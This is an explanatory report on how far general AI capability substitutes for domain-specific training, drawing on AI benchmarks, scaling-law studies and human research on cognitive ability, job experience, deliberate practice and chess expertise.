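# How far general capability substitutes for domain-specific training in strong AI systems

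## What is being compared when general capability is set against domain training?

General capability is what an AI system can do across many unrelated tasks. Domain-specific training is training on the data, tasks or feedback of one field, beyond what a general model gets from that field. A general model is one that its developer trains and sells for use across fields, such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. A specialised model is one that its developer trained, or trained further, mainly for one field or task, such as sorting reports of terrorist attacks by type. Both can often do the same job, and people who build and buy AI systems disagree about when the general model makes the specialised one unnecessary. The answer also matters for safety, because it helps determine whether a model can become dangerous in a field that nobody set out to train it in.

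Many commercial tools fit neither description. A specialised product is built for one field by adding search, documents or instructions to a language model, with or without further training. A legal research assistant, for example, may use an unmodified general model. If the assistant beats the model alone on legal questions, the improvement may come from its search engine and document collection rather than from any training in law.

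One measure of general capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI produces by combining scores from many benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models) into one number. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Combining the scores does not establish that a single general factor lies behind them, as psychologists have argued one does for people's scores. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the index and still be very capable in its own field.

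### How a language model learns a field

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The network is a program with millions or billions of adjustable numerical weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, divides language model development into stages. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous and varied body of text through the network for weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce prediction errors. This produces a base model with broad knowledge that isn't specialized for any task.

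Most companies do not disclose what is in their training text. The Allen Institute for AI published everything, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% came from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs, 6.9% from computer code and 2.6% from web pages about mathematics. The developers then trained the model on another 100 billion tokens, with more emphasis on mathematics, code and question answering. To make part of this material, they generated 100 similar problems for each of the 7,500 practice problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark. A short trial run on equal parts of these problems and web text raised the model's MATH score by 13.2 points. Olmo 3 is a general model by any ordinary definition, but it also received a good deal of deliberate training in mathematics.

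The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations for a chatbot or radiological images for a medical system. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the training procedure rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from human preferences or, where answers can be checked, as in mathematics and programming, from an automatic test. Reinforcement learning can also include practice in a specific field. For example, NVIDIA built a finance exercise for its pair of general models, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), in which the larger model searches American companies' official filings, extracts evidence and submits an answer with its sources.

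A model can also get field knowledge after training. Northeastern University's *Context Matters* (2026) uses the example of invoice coding, which means deciding which account each item on a bill belongs to. A user can write the company's rules into the prompt. A retrieval system can find the most similar past invoices and give them to the model. An agent, meaning a model that works in steps using software tools, can look up vendors in a database and check its totals with a calculator. None of this changes the model's weights. General capability can't replace some of this information, because even a very capable model has to be given or look up how a particular customer splits the cost of lawn mowing between its properties.

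### A general model has usually trained in the field already

In most fields, a general model has also been trained on material from the domain, so comparing it with a specialised model does not set ability against training. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The sources include Common Crawl (a huge public archive of web pages), scanned or otherwise acquired physical texts, and private datasets from "diverse domains". Anthropic gives no breakdown by field, so outsiders cannot tell how much legal or medical text the model was trained on. Research on open web archives suggests that few fields are missing entirely. The topics that *Organize the Web* (2025) lists in a cleaned web corpus include finance, crime and law, health, industry, and science and technology.

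A small share of a large corpus can still contain a lot of text. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) puts mathematics and code at about 0.3% of one generic web corpus. The same share of a 10-trillion-token corpus would be 30 billion tokens. ConfliBERT, a respected specialised model for research on armed conflict, was pretrained on 33 million tokens in total, roughly a thousandth of that. A finding that "general beats specialised" therefore often means that broad training that includes the field beats narrow training in it.

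Developers have further blurred the distinction between general capability and domain training by building specialist models and merging them into a general one. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate expert model for each of several domains, such as mathematics and coding, first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. A single student model then writes its own answers and is trained to bring its word-by-word probabilities closer to those of the relevant expert. The larger of NVIDIA's two models was merged in a similar way, and *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) names DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Omni as further cases. When such a model outscores a mathematics specialist, its score partly reflects specialist training in mathematics.

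A general model's training data has gaps. Most customer-support conversations, clinical notes and internal company files never reach the public web. Developers buy some private data, but a general model's exposure to such material is probably patchy, and nobody outside the developer can check it.

### Three questions that often get confused

The question of whether a general model is better than a specialised one can mean at least three things, and evidence on one of them is little help in answering the others.

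One version of the comparison holds model size and training budget equal and tests whether it is better to spend part of that budget on data from the field. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, comes close to a controlled test. The researchers pretrained models with one billion weights on 200 billion tokens, then fine-tuned each on 300 million tokens from one field. For some models, data from that field also made up as much as 5% of the pretraining text. After fine-tuning, these models had lower prediction error on unseen text from the field than the others did, by 2.0% for symbolic music, 1.5% for mathematical proofs and 0.8% for chemistry.

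Those percentages look tiny, so the researchers also compared them with the effect of size. They trained a model of three billion weights without early field data and measured how much of its advantage the small field-trained model could recover. It recovered 133% for proofs, 81% for music and 23% for chemistry. Early field training therefore helped more than tripling the model's size only for proofs. It helped least for chemistry, which the researchers consider closer to ordinary web text. They estimate that the small model costs more to train and makes up the difference only after processing about a trillion tokens. All these models are far smaller than current commercial ones, and the company has an interest in the finding that careful choice of data is worthwhile.

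Buyers usually face a different comparison, between this year's general model, which is often much larger, and a specialised model from a year or two ago. The result can help a hospital decide what to buy, but it cannot show why one model won, because size, training methods, total data and field data all differ. The newer model does not always win. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, Meher (2026) fine-tuned ModernBERT, a general model pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, to classify terrorist attacks, and compared it with the older, specialised ConfliBERT. ConfliBERT scored 79.34% and ModernBERT 75.46%. Meher attributes the gap almost entirely to three rare types of attack, and expects the value of field pretraining to keep shrinking because general models now learn from so much news about conflict. But those three types make up only 1.7% of the labels, so missed cases alone cannot account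 for a gap of nearly four points, though false alarms might account for the rest.

Neither comparison settles what happens when the general model has almost no training in the field. This is the version that matters for new sciences, secret work and private records, and it is the nearest thing to a test of general capability on its own. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, offers a way to put a number on it. He took a model of 2.8 billion weights at 15 points in its pretraining, fine-tuned each version on small samples from five datasets, and fitted this formula to the results:

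loss = (A · p^(−α) + G) · f^(−β) + E

Loss is prediction error, so lower is better. The amount of pretraining is p, the amount of fine-tuning data is f, and E is the error that no training can remove. As p grows without limit, the term with A shrinks to zero, leaving G, which Barnett calls the transfer gap. If G were zero, enough general pretraining would bring the error down to E with hardly any fine-tuning data, but if G is large, more pretraining eventually stops helping and only fine-tuning data can reduce the error further.

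The fitted gap was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers, 1.3 for a statistics textbook and 2.6 for an encyclopedia of an invented universe, whose contents could not have been in any pretraining corpus. The gap for a house cat's genome was only 0.55, which surprised Barnett, who suspects that the sequence has little structure for a model to learn. The study used one small model and five datasets, so it is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about the size of the gap.

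### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can replace the other, and complements if each makes the other more useful. Whether general capability and domain training are substitutes or complements can determine which system performs better. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | General capability | Domain training | Performance if the inputs add | Performance if they multiply |
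|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Specialist | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Which of the two systems ranks higher depends on the rule that combines their inputs. The meaning of "general" doesn't determine which rule holds in radiology or contract law, so the question is empirical.

Even when performance is the product of capability and domain training, a generalist can overtake a specialist by becoming more capable. If the generalist's capability rises from 5 to 7 while its domain training stays at 1, its score rises to 7, above the specialist's 6. With no domain training it would score zero at any level of capability, but few general models have had no training in a given public field. Two inputs can therefore be complements and still substitute for each other over a wide range.

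In an early experiment at OpenAI, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (*Scaling Laws for Transfer*, 2021) pretrained models on ordinary text, fine-tuned them on Python, and calculated how much extra Python data a model without pretraining would have needed to do as well. Pretraining in effect multiplied the Python data, which makes the two complements. But a larger model could also substitute for Python data. When that data was scarce, making the model ten times larger helped about as much as having a hundred times more data. The multiplier shrank as Python data became plentiful, and for the smallest models with the most data, pretraining hurt performance. The experiment covers only one pair of domains and uses models that are now very old, so the ten-to-hundred ratio should not be applied to medicine or law.

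Two terms multiplied in a formula don't necessarily represent complements. Barnett's formula multiplies a general term by a field term, but both are sources of error. Suppose extra field data cuts the field term from 0.8 to 0.7. With little pretraining, when the general term is 3, this lowers the loss by 0.3. With more pretraining, when the general term is 1, it lowers the loss by only 0.1. General training has therefore made field data less useful, as expected if the two are substitutes.

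### Correlation, variance explained and interaction

Studies of people and of AI models mostly report these relationships as correlations. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two measurements follow a straight line. A value of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring r gives the variance explained, which is the share of the differences in one measurement that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.5 explains 25% of the variance, and one of 0.3 explains 9%.

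A test can be useful even if it explains only a small share of the variation in job performance. If test scores and performance correlate at 0.5 and both follow a bell curve, the best guess is that a candidate who scores higher than 84% of people on the test will perform better than about 69% of them on the job. That helps an employer choose among hundreds of applicants, but it is a poor basis for judging any one of them.

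With two predictors, a researcher can fit an equation of this form:

performance = a + b · (general capability) + c · (domain training) + d · (general capability × domain training)

The last term is the interaction. If d is zero, an extra unit of domain training helps every system equally. If d is positive, the extra unit helps more capable systems more, so general capability and domain training are complements. If d is negative, it helps them less, so the two are substitutes. In the invented example, an extra unit of domain training adds 1 point to either system under the adding rule. Under the multiplying rule, it adds 5 points to the generalist and 2 to the specialist.

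These statistics can mislead when the predictors are correlated, as they usually are in AI. A newer general model tends to have both more general capability and more training text from every field. A high correlation between the Epoch Capabilities Index and medical exam scores could therefore result from general capability or from the extra medical text. Separating the two requires models that differ in one but not the other, and these are scarce outside purpose-built experiments.

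Whether two inputs interact also depends on the scale of measurement. If performance is the product of two inputs, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. A researcher who records all three as logarithms will therefore find that the inputs add and that d is zero, even though the specialist in the table still comes out ahead. Benchmark scores have no natural scale, so a reported interaction between general capability and domain training may come from the scoring as much as from the models.

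## When does general ability predict how well people do a job?

Employers and armed forces have tested tens of thousands of people who do the same jobs but differ in general ability, with experience ranging from a few weeks to more than ten years. These records give psychologists evidence that AI researchers mostly lack about how much general ability still matters after plenty of training.

Psychologists estimate general cognitive ability by pooling scores on tasks such as arithmetic, vocabulary and spatial reasoning. In personnel research, a test's validity is the correlation between people's scores on it and their job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor.

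### From 0.51 to 0.22

In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the validity of general ability, meaning its correlation with job performance, at 0.51. Their summary of meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, became the standard reference in the field. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Paul Sackett, Zhang and colleagues explain why they had lowered the estimate to 0.31 a year earlier. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), a meta-analysis that Sackett also worked on, uses only studies from this century and estimates the validity at 0.22, based on 153 samples and 40,740 people. These three estimates imply that general ability explains 26%, 10% and 5% of the variance in job performance, respectively.

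The first fall, to 0.31, happened mainly because Sackett's team corrected the raw correlations differently. Both estimates use 20th-century data, so changes in work explain little of the fall. The second fall comes from new data. Sackett and colleagues point out that the studies behind the 0.51 are at least 50 years old and mostly covered manufacturing jobs. The newer meta-analysis suggests that jobs now involve more teamwork, so supervisors' ratings partly reflect how well people cooperate, which depends less on cognitive ability.

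That explanation is plausible but untested. One could as easily argue that work has become more complex and should reward ability more. In *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, Kulikowski (2023) notes that validity rises with job complexity. He objects that the 0.51 estimate applied to jobs of medium complexity, while the 0.31 estimate mixes jobs of every kind.

*Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) shows what validities of about this size mean for hiring. In its example, 20% of applicants would succeed in the job, and the employer hires the tenth who score highest on a test. If the test has a validity of 0.50, 52% of those hired succeed. The figure is 37% at a validity of 0.30 and 31% at 0.20, compared with 20% if the employer hired at random.

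### The dispute over range restriction

Researchers usually correct a raw validity for two things, one of which is noise in supervisors' ratings. Noise lowers the correlation, so they divide the raw figure by the square root of the ratings' reliability. With the reliability of 0.60 that Sackett's team generally uses, the raw average of 0.16 in this century's studies becomes 0.21.

The other correction is for range restriction. An employer wants to know how well a test would sort applicants, but only the people who got the job have performance ratings. If hiring has removed most of the low scorers, the remaining employees have similar scores, and the correlation among them is weaker than it would be among all applicants. The simplest correction is:

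corrected r = U · r / √(1 + (U² − 1) · r²)

Here r is the correlation among employees, and U is the standard deviation of test scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among employees. Suppose r is 0.25 and U is 1.5. The numerator is 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, and the denominator is √(1 + 1.25 × 0.0625) = 1.038, so the corrected correlation is 0.36. If U is only 1.06, the corrected correlation is 0.26. This formula assumes that the employer hired people based on the test itself. Other versions cover hiring based on something related to the test.

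The main disagreement is over the value of U. In about 80% of validity studies, researchers test current employees, so they have no applicant scores to compare. When Hunter analysed a large set of US government data in 1983, he pooled employees from many jobs and used them as a stand-in for applicants, which gave him a U of about 1.5.

Sackett and colleagues argue that a value this large is implausible for studies of existing employees. Employers hired most of these people using things like interviews and references, not the test that researchers later gave them. Hiring on something only moderately related to ability narrows the range of ability a little. The range would narrow a lot only if the basis for hiring correlated with the test above about 0.70 and the employer rejected at least 90% of applicants. Sackett and colleagues therefore leave the correlation uncorrected when there is no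 good estimate of U, and accept that it may be slightly too low.

Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) reply in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* that a lack of information about restriction is not evidence that there was none. They cite earlier work in which employees' scores on ability tests were only about 70% as spread out as applicants' scores, a U of about 1.4. They prefer to estimate the applicants' spread from national figures for job applicants, reduced somewhat because people who apply for the same job are more alike than applicants in general. Kulikowski adds that employers select for ability even when they never test it, because they ask for degrees and hold interviews, both of which correlate with ability. People also tend to move towards jobs that suit their level of ability.

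Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, answer with two pieces of evidence. The first is a newer batch of the same government data, about as large as Hunter's. His method gives a U of only 1.06 there, after a reduction because applicants to a single job resemble one another. The second is a 1984 meta-analysis that Oh and colleagues had cited against them. It found a validity of 0.34 in studies of existing employees, 0.30 where employers tested applicants but ignored the scores, and 0.26 where employers used the scores to hire. This pattern fits Sackett's argument that restriction is worst when the employer selects on the test itself, although the studies may have differed in other ways.

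The best value for the old data may lie between the two sides' figures. Salgado and Moscoso, in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, went back to 467 technical reports on the government test. Their figures imply a U of about 1.3, compared with Hunter's 1.5. Sackett and colleagues reduce the 1.3 to about 1.16 by making the same allowance for similar applicants, and at that value the 0.25 in the worked example becomes 0.29. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates and general mental ability*, also trace part of the overcorrection to the use of national norms instead of recent local applicants. The debate continues, and several of the critics have since co-written *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

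However the dispute ends, it is unlikely to restore the estimate of 0.51 for present-day jobs. Even if Hunter's U of 1.5 applied to every study from this century, the formula above would raise the estimate of 0.21 only to about 0.30.

A bigger uncertainty is what counts as performance. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, cite a large US Army study in which ability correlated at only 0.15 with a measure drawn from supervisors' and colleagues' ratings, but at 0.65 with tested proficiency in general soldiering. Both figures are corrected for range restriction. Ratings reflect effort and conduct over months, whereas a test shows what people can do when they try hard. AI benchmarks are more like the tests, so 0.22 is probably the wrong human figure to compare them with.

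### Tests of the job itself

Employers can also test what applicants already know about a job, or have them do a sample of the work. Sackett and colleagues compare these methods with general ability:

| Predictor of job performance | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work-sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
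| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

In the revised figures, job knowledge predicts job performance clearly better than general ability does, and work samples predict it only slightly better. These figures are averages over studies that vary widely. For general ability, about one study in ten would have a true validity below 0.13.

The revised estimates also reduce how much ability adds to other predictors. Sackett's team combined six predictors, including ability, structured interviews and a personality measure, and then gave ability no weight. This lowered the combination's validity from 0.66 to 0.46 with the old estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 with the new ones, because the other predictors could make up for most of what the ability test had contributed.

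But a job-knowledge test is useless for choosing among school leavers who have never done the work, and a general test may be the only practical option there. Sackett and colleagues also still consider ability the best available predictor when the employer will provide long and expensive training. Ability and success in job training have an average correlation of around 0.50, although nobody has yet re-examined those correlations in light of the dispute over range restriction.

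The figure for years of experience is very low, but time spent in a job is a poor measure of what someone has learned. People probably learn more in the early months than in the later years. Studies that follow performance across different lengths of service give a more accurate estimate of how much experience matters.

### Does experience erase the advantage?

If less able workers only need more time to catch up, the correlation between ability and performance should shrink towards zero as people gain experience. In early laboratory studies, general ability did matter less, and task-specific skills mattered more, as people practised simple tasks of perception and movement.

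The largest test with real work uses data from the US armed forces, which set out in 1980 to develop better measures of job performance. Researchers scored service members on hands-on tasks from their own jobs. Hambrick and colleagues reanalysed the data for 10,088 people in 31 jobs, comparing these scores with scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which measures mathematical and verbal ability and is used in military recruitment.

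| Time in service | People | Correlation between ability and hands-on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 months | 747 | 0.34 |
| 13 to 24 months | 5,234 | 0.21 |
| 25 to 36 months | 2,338 | 0.19 |
| 37 months or more | 1,769 | 0.22 |

The correlation between ability and performance drops after the first year and then stays roughly level. Over the whole sample, extra ability helped experienced people slightly less than inexperienced people. This interaction was statistically significant but explained only 0.05% of the variance in performance, so for practical purposes the effects of ability and experience were additive.

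These are raw correlations, and the military had already turned away many low scorers, so the true values are probably higher. In an earlier analysis of 23 of the jobs, correcting for this range restriction raised the median correlation from 0.26 to 0.38.

A smaller Army study of 1,474 soldiers in four jobs, including cooks and tank crew, had similar results. Among soldiers with up to five years of experience, the correlation between ability and work-sample scores stayed between 0.38 and 0.42. Beyond five years, higher- and lower-ability soldiers seemed to converge on most measures, but only one of twelve tests for an interaction between ability and experience was significant, and that one was hard to interpret.

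McDaniel's 1986 study of 16,058 civilian workers, which Hambrick and colleagues also report, covered longer careers and used supervisors' ratings. The correlation between ability and ratings declined somewhat with experience but was still 0.20 among people with more than ten years in the job, or 0.29 after correction. All these studies compare different people at different stages, so departures and promotions could hide some convergence. Even so, if the advantage faded with practice, it would be odd for it to be so visible after a decade. How ability relates to performance after 20 years is unknown.

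People with less general ability may still catch up in some kinds of work. The psychologist Phillip Ackerman distinguishes consistent tasks from changing ones. In a consistent task, the materials, rules and order of steps stay the same, so people can learn to do it without much thought. As they practice, general ability should matter less, and speed of perception and movement should matter more. A task that keeps changing continues to require attention and reasoning, so general ability should still matter.

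In 2001, Farrell and McDaniel tested this idea on the civilian data. In simple jobs, the correlation between ability and performance fell with experience, as Ackerman would predict. But it rose slightly in jobs that required a high tolerance for repetition, where he would also predict a fall. Whole jobs may be too broad a category for this test, because most include both kinds of task. An accounts clerk, for example, enters figures in the same way every day but occasionally has to work out why they don't balance.

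Studies of particular skills, from surgery to music, are less help. Hambrick and colleagues found 15 that tested whether expertise weakens the effect of ability. Three found that it does, ten did not, and two were mixed or unclear. Most had fewer than 100 participants. In one of the better ones, 86 pilots and 96 non-pilots had to recall and understand air traffic control commands. General ability explained 29% of the variance in performance and expertise explained another 37%, with no sign that the effect of ability depended on expertise.

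### A rate of exchange

The military data also allow a rough estimate of how much experience makes up for a given difference in ability. Hambrick and colleagues fitted this equation:

performance = 50.031 + 0.096 · A + 8.119 · E − 0.052 · A · E

A is a person's percentile on the ability test minus the average, and E is the logarithm of their experience minus the average logarithm. The chapter does not include the following conversion from ability into experience.

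For someone with average experience, 40 more percentile points of ability add 40 × 0.096 = 3.84 points of performance, a little over a third of a standard deviation. For someone of average ability to gain as much from experience, E has to rise by 3.84 / 8.119 = 0.47. That means multiplying experience by 10^0.47, or about three, if the logarithm is base 10, and by about 1.6 if it is natural.

The chapter does not give the base of the logarithm, but its other figures suggest that it is 10. They imply that E has a standard deviation of about 0.21. In base 10, most people would be within a factor of 1.6 of the average, which fits a sample in which three-quarters had between one and three years of service. With natural logarithms, the factor would be 1.2, which is much too small for these data.

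The interaction changes the answer slightly. According to the equation, a soldier 20 percentile points below average in ability would need about 2.6 times as much experience to catch up with a colleague who is 20 points above average and has average experience. If the colleague has two years of service, that is a little over five years.

This is a crude estimate. Ability alone accounts for 4.4% of the variance in performance and experience alone for 2.8%, so many individuals will not fit the pattern. Experience was also not randomly assigned, and people who stayed for five years may have differed from those who left. Group averages show less catching up than the equation predicts. In the earlier analysis, the lowest of four ability groups had still not reached the highest group's starting level after more than three years. A logarithmic curve probably overstates how much later years of experience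 can add.

The exchange rate must also differ between jobs. Schmidt and Hunter (2004), in *General mental ability in the world of work*, concluded that ability generally predicts performance better than experience does. But a post on an IQ-test provider's forum, *The validity of general cognitive ability predicting job-specific performance is stable*, discusses a study of the same 31 military jobs and reports that time in service was the better predictor in many of them, especially in the Navy and the Air Force. The post is a weak source, but its point is reasonable. A single rate for 31 occupations averages over jobs where ability matters a lot and jobs where it matters little.

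### Ability as a faster way to learn

A 1986 study by Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge found a correlation of 0.46 between ability scores and job knowledge. The usual explanation, which Kulikowski repeats in his defence of ability testing, is that more able people learn the job faster, end up knowing more about it, and so do it better. The correlation of about 0.50 between ability and success in training fits this explanation.

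Roughly half of the effect of ability on job performance runs through job knowledge, based on the 0.46 correlation between the two predictors and the 2022 validities of 0.40 for job knowledge and 0.31 for ability. In a regression with both predictors, the coefficient for knowledge is (0.40 − 0.46 × 0.31) / (1 − 0.46²) = 0.33. The path from ability through knowledge to performance therefore accounts for 0.46 × 0.33 = 0.15 of the 0.31. This estimate is rough because the three figures come from different samples, and the real share could well be larger because written tests miss some of what workers know.

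If ability works in this way, a study that compares ability with knowledge will underrate ability, because some of the knowledge results from ability. Ability and training can then also be complements while people are learning, since a more able person learns more from the same course. Among people already in the job, the effects of the two may still simply add up, as they roughly do in the military data. For the comparison with AI, it matters that the human evidence is about people who received training. Studies of job performance include almost nobody with high ability and no contact with the field, who would have had no chance to use that ability to learn it.

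### Scientists and forecasters

Science is a harder test, because almost everyone in it has already been selected several times for academic performance. Early studies found almost no relationship between ability and scientific success. Among 224 biochemists, IQ and the number of citations to their work correlated at −0.05, and among 6,300 people with doctorates, the correlations with ability at school were between 0.04 and 0.10.

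Larger datasets show a modest relationship between general ability and performance. Hambrick and colleagues report a 2001 meta-analysis of 1,753 samples on the Graduate Record Examination, an American admission test for graduate study that has a general version and versions for particular subjects. After corrections, the general test correlated with later citations at 0.20 and the subject tests at 0.24. For research output, the correlations were 0.10 and 0.21. Knowledge of the field therefore predicted citations somewhat better than general ability did, and research output about twice as well.

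Differences in general ability still predict achievement at the very top of the range. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth gave a university admission test to children by age 13 and followed more than 2,300 who scored in the top 1%. Those at the 99.9th percentile were about five times as likely as those at the 99.1st to publish in a scientific or technical journal, and about three times as likely to receive a patent. Both outcomes are rare, so their correlation with test scores could be low despite these large ratios. High scores may also have helped the children get into better universities, and early mathematical talent is partly specialised. The study is still evidence against the idea that ability stops mattering above some threshold.

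Specialists have had little advantage in political forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 experts over about two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Experts were hardly more accurate in their own specialty than well-informed people from outside it, and simple statistical rules were more accurate than either. Undergraduates who had read only short briefings did worse, so some background knowledge helped. Experts who drew on many ideas tended to be more accurate than those who applied a single big theory to everything.

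Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later ran the Good Judgment Project, which entered thousands of volunteers in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to 2015. They called the top 2% superforecasters. Most were not specialists in the subjects of the questions. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the superforecasters scored higher than about 80% of the public on intelligence tests. Commitment to self-improvement and to revising one's beliefs predicted success about three times as strongly as intelligence did.

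The popular claim that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts by 30% comes from comparing their project's best method of combining forecasts with an internal market in which analysts traded predictions. The method of combining forecasts may therefore explain part of the gap. The questions also suited generalists, because most had an answer within about a year and forecasters could research them in public sources. A capable newcomer could learn much of the relevant background in an evening, whereas nobody can learn surgery or aircraft repair that way.

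## When does specialised practice matter more than general ability in people?

Even a very clever person can't learn to play a violin concerto from an evening of reading. The psychologist Anders Ericsson went further and argued that people become experts through practice, and that talent has very little to do with it. His claim prompted research mostly on games, music and sport, where performance is fairly easy to score and people often start young. Practice accounts for much more of the variance in performance in these fields than experience does in the military jobs, but it rarely makes ability irrelevant.

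### Deliberate practice

Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer set out their theory of deliberate practice in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (1993). They defined such practice as structured activity designed specifically to improve performance, such as repeating a hard passage slowly until it is clean, rather than playing favourite pieces with friends. They asked violinists to estimate their weekly practice for each year they had played. By their estimates, the best violinists had practised for an average of more than 10,000 hours by the age of 20, compared with about 7,800 for the good players and 4,600 for the least accomplished group.

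The journalist Malcolm Gladwell based his "10,000-hour rule" on the highest figure, which is only an average. Gobet and Campitelli found that chess masters had practised for between about 3,000 and more than 23,000 hours.

Ericsson's team thought that, apart from their effect on height and body size, genes "have little direct impact on ultimate adult performance", though they might affect a person's willingness to practise. *Toward a multifactorial model of expertise* (Hambrick, 2018) quotes and disputes this claim. If Ericsson's team were right, training in a field would almost completely replace general ability.

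Macnamara (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, tested the theory with a meta-analysis of 88 studies and 11,135 people. The average correlation between hours of deliberate practice and performance was 0.35, which means that practice explained 12% of the variance. The figure varied a lot between fields:

| Field | Participants | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 1,291 | 0.51 | 26% |
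| Music | 1,259 | 0.46 | 21% |
| Sports | 2,633 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Education | 5,631 | 0.21 | 4% |
| Professions | 321 | 0.05 | under 1% |

A later correction to the paper changed these figures slightly but not the pattern.

Training can be important in the professions even if it explains little of the variation in performance among professionals. If every surgeon in a study had trained for exactly ten years, training would explain none of the differences between them, even though surgery requires it. The professional samples are also tiny and probably include almost nobody without training. Talent is not the only source of the unexplained variance; some of it comes from teaching, motivation, starting age, luck and measurement error.

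Practice is hard to measure, because few people remember how much they practised as children. Random errors of memory make the correlation between practice and performance look weaker than it is. When some of the same researchers allowed for unreliable measures in an earlier analysis of chess and music, practice explained about a third of the variance in performance. But memory may also exaggerate the effect, because successful people may overestimate how hard they worked. Practice explained 20% of the variance when researchers interviewed people about their past, 12% when they used questionnaires, and 5% when someone had kept a log. The log studies may differ in other ways too, such as the fields and periods they cover.

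Ericsson rejected the meta-analysis, partly because it counted activities that no teacher had designed. Macnamara (2016) replied that Ericsson himself wrote in 1998 that performers could design their own deliberate practice. A narrower definition of deliberate practice might well produce a higher correlation with performance, but it would also make the theory harder to apply to fields where experts mostly teach themselves.

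The correlations also don't establish that practice caused the success. The psychologist Robert Sternberg pointed out in 1996 that people tend to give up things they do badly, so those with talent may accumulate more hours of practice. *Practice Does Not Make Perfect* (Mosing, Madison and colleagues, 2014), a study of 10,500 Swedish twins, partly tested this by comparing identical twins who had practised music for different amounts of time. The twin with more practice was no better at telling rhythms, melodies and pitches apart. But this was a test of hearing, so it doesn't show that the twin with less practice could play the piano equally well.

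*Testing the Deliberate Practice Theory* (Ullén, 2024) used a similar listening test with 6,471 twins. Genes accounted for a larger share of the differences among people who had practised a lot, whereas Ericsson's theory implies that genetic differences should matter less as people practise more. The share grew because the amount of variation due to genes stayed the same while variation from other sources shrank. These genes could affect something specific to music, such as the ability to hear small differences in pitch, rather than general intelligence.

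### What practice stores in memory

The best-known account of what an expert has learned comes from chess. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon gave a master, a good amateur and a beginner five seconds to look at a position from a real game, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. From middle-game positions with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared and all three could place only a few.

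A better general memory would have helped with both kinds of board. Chase and Simon concluded that the master was remembering familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. To find the chunks, they had players copy a board that stayed in view and noted which pieces each player put down after a single glance. Players usually placed these pieces within two seconds of one another, and the pieces tended to be next to each other, share a colour or defend one another. In the memory test, the players also placed pieces in quick bursts separated by longer pauses, and the master's bursts contained more pieces.

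Simon and Kevin Gilmartin later used a computer simulation to estimate that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 such patterns. In Chase and Simon's theory, each pattern also brings plausible moves to mind, so a master can notice a good move before calculating much. This knowledge is of little use outside chess, since an arrangement of king, rook and pawns has no counterpart in a legal contract.

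Gobet and Simon pooled later experiments in 1996 and found that strong chess players remember random positions slightly better than weaker players do, although their advantage had first seemed limited to real positions. The small advantage on random boards probably arises because even these contain a few familiar patterns.

An experiment by Ericsson, Chase and Steve Faloon shows how narrow trained memory can be. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980) describes a student who practised recalling strings of digits for about 230 hours and raised his span from a normal seven digits to 79. He was a keen runner and had learned to store groups of digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a near-record mile. When the researchers gave him letters instead, his span fell back to about six.

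### Does ability still matter among experts?

Only three of the 15 studies on whether expertise weakens the effect of general ability on performance found that it does. If experts eventually relied on stored patterns alone, general ability should stop predicting their performance. The details of individual studies explain part of the disagreement between the results.

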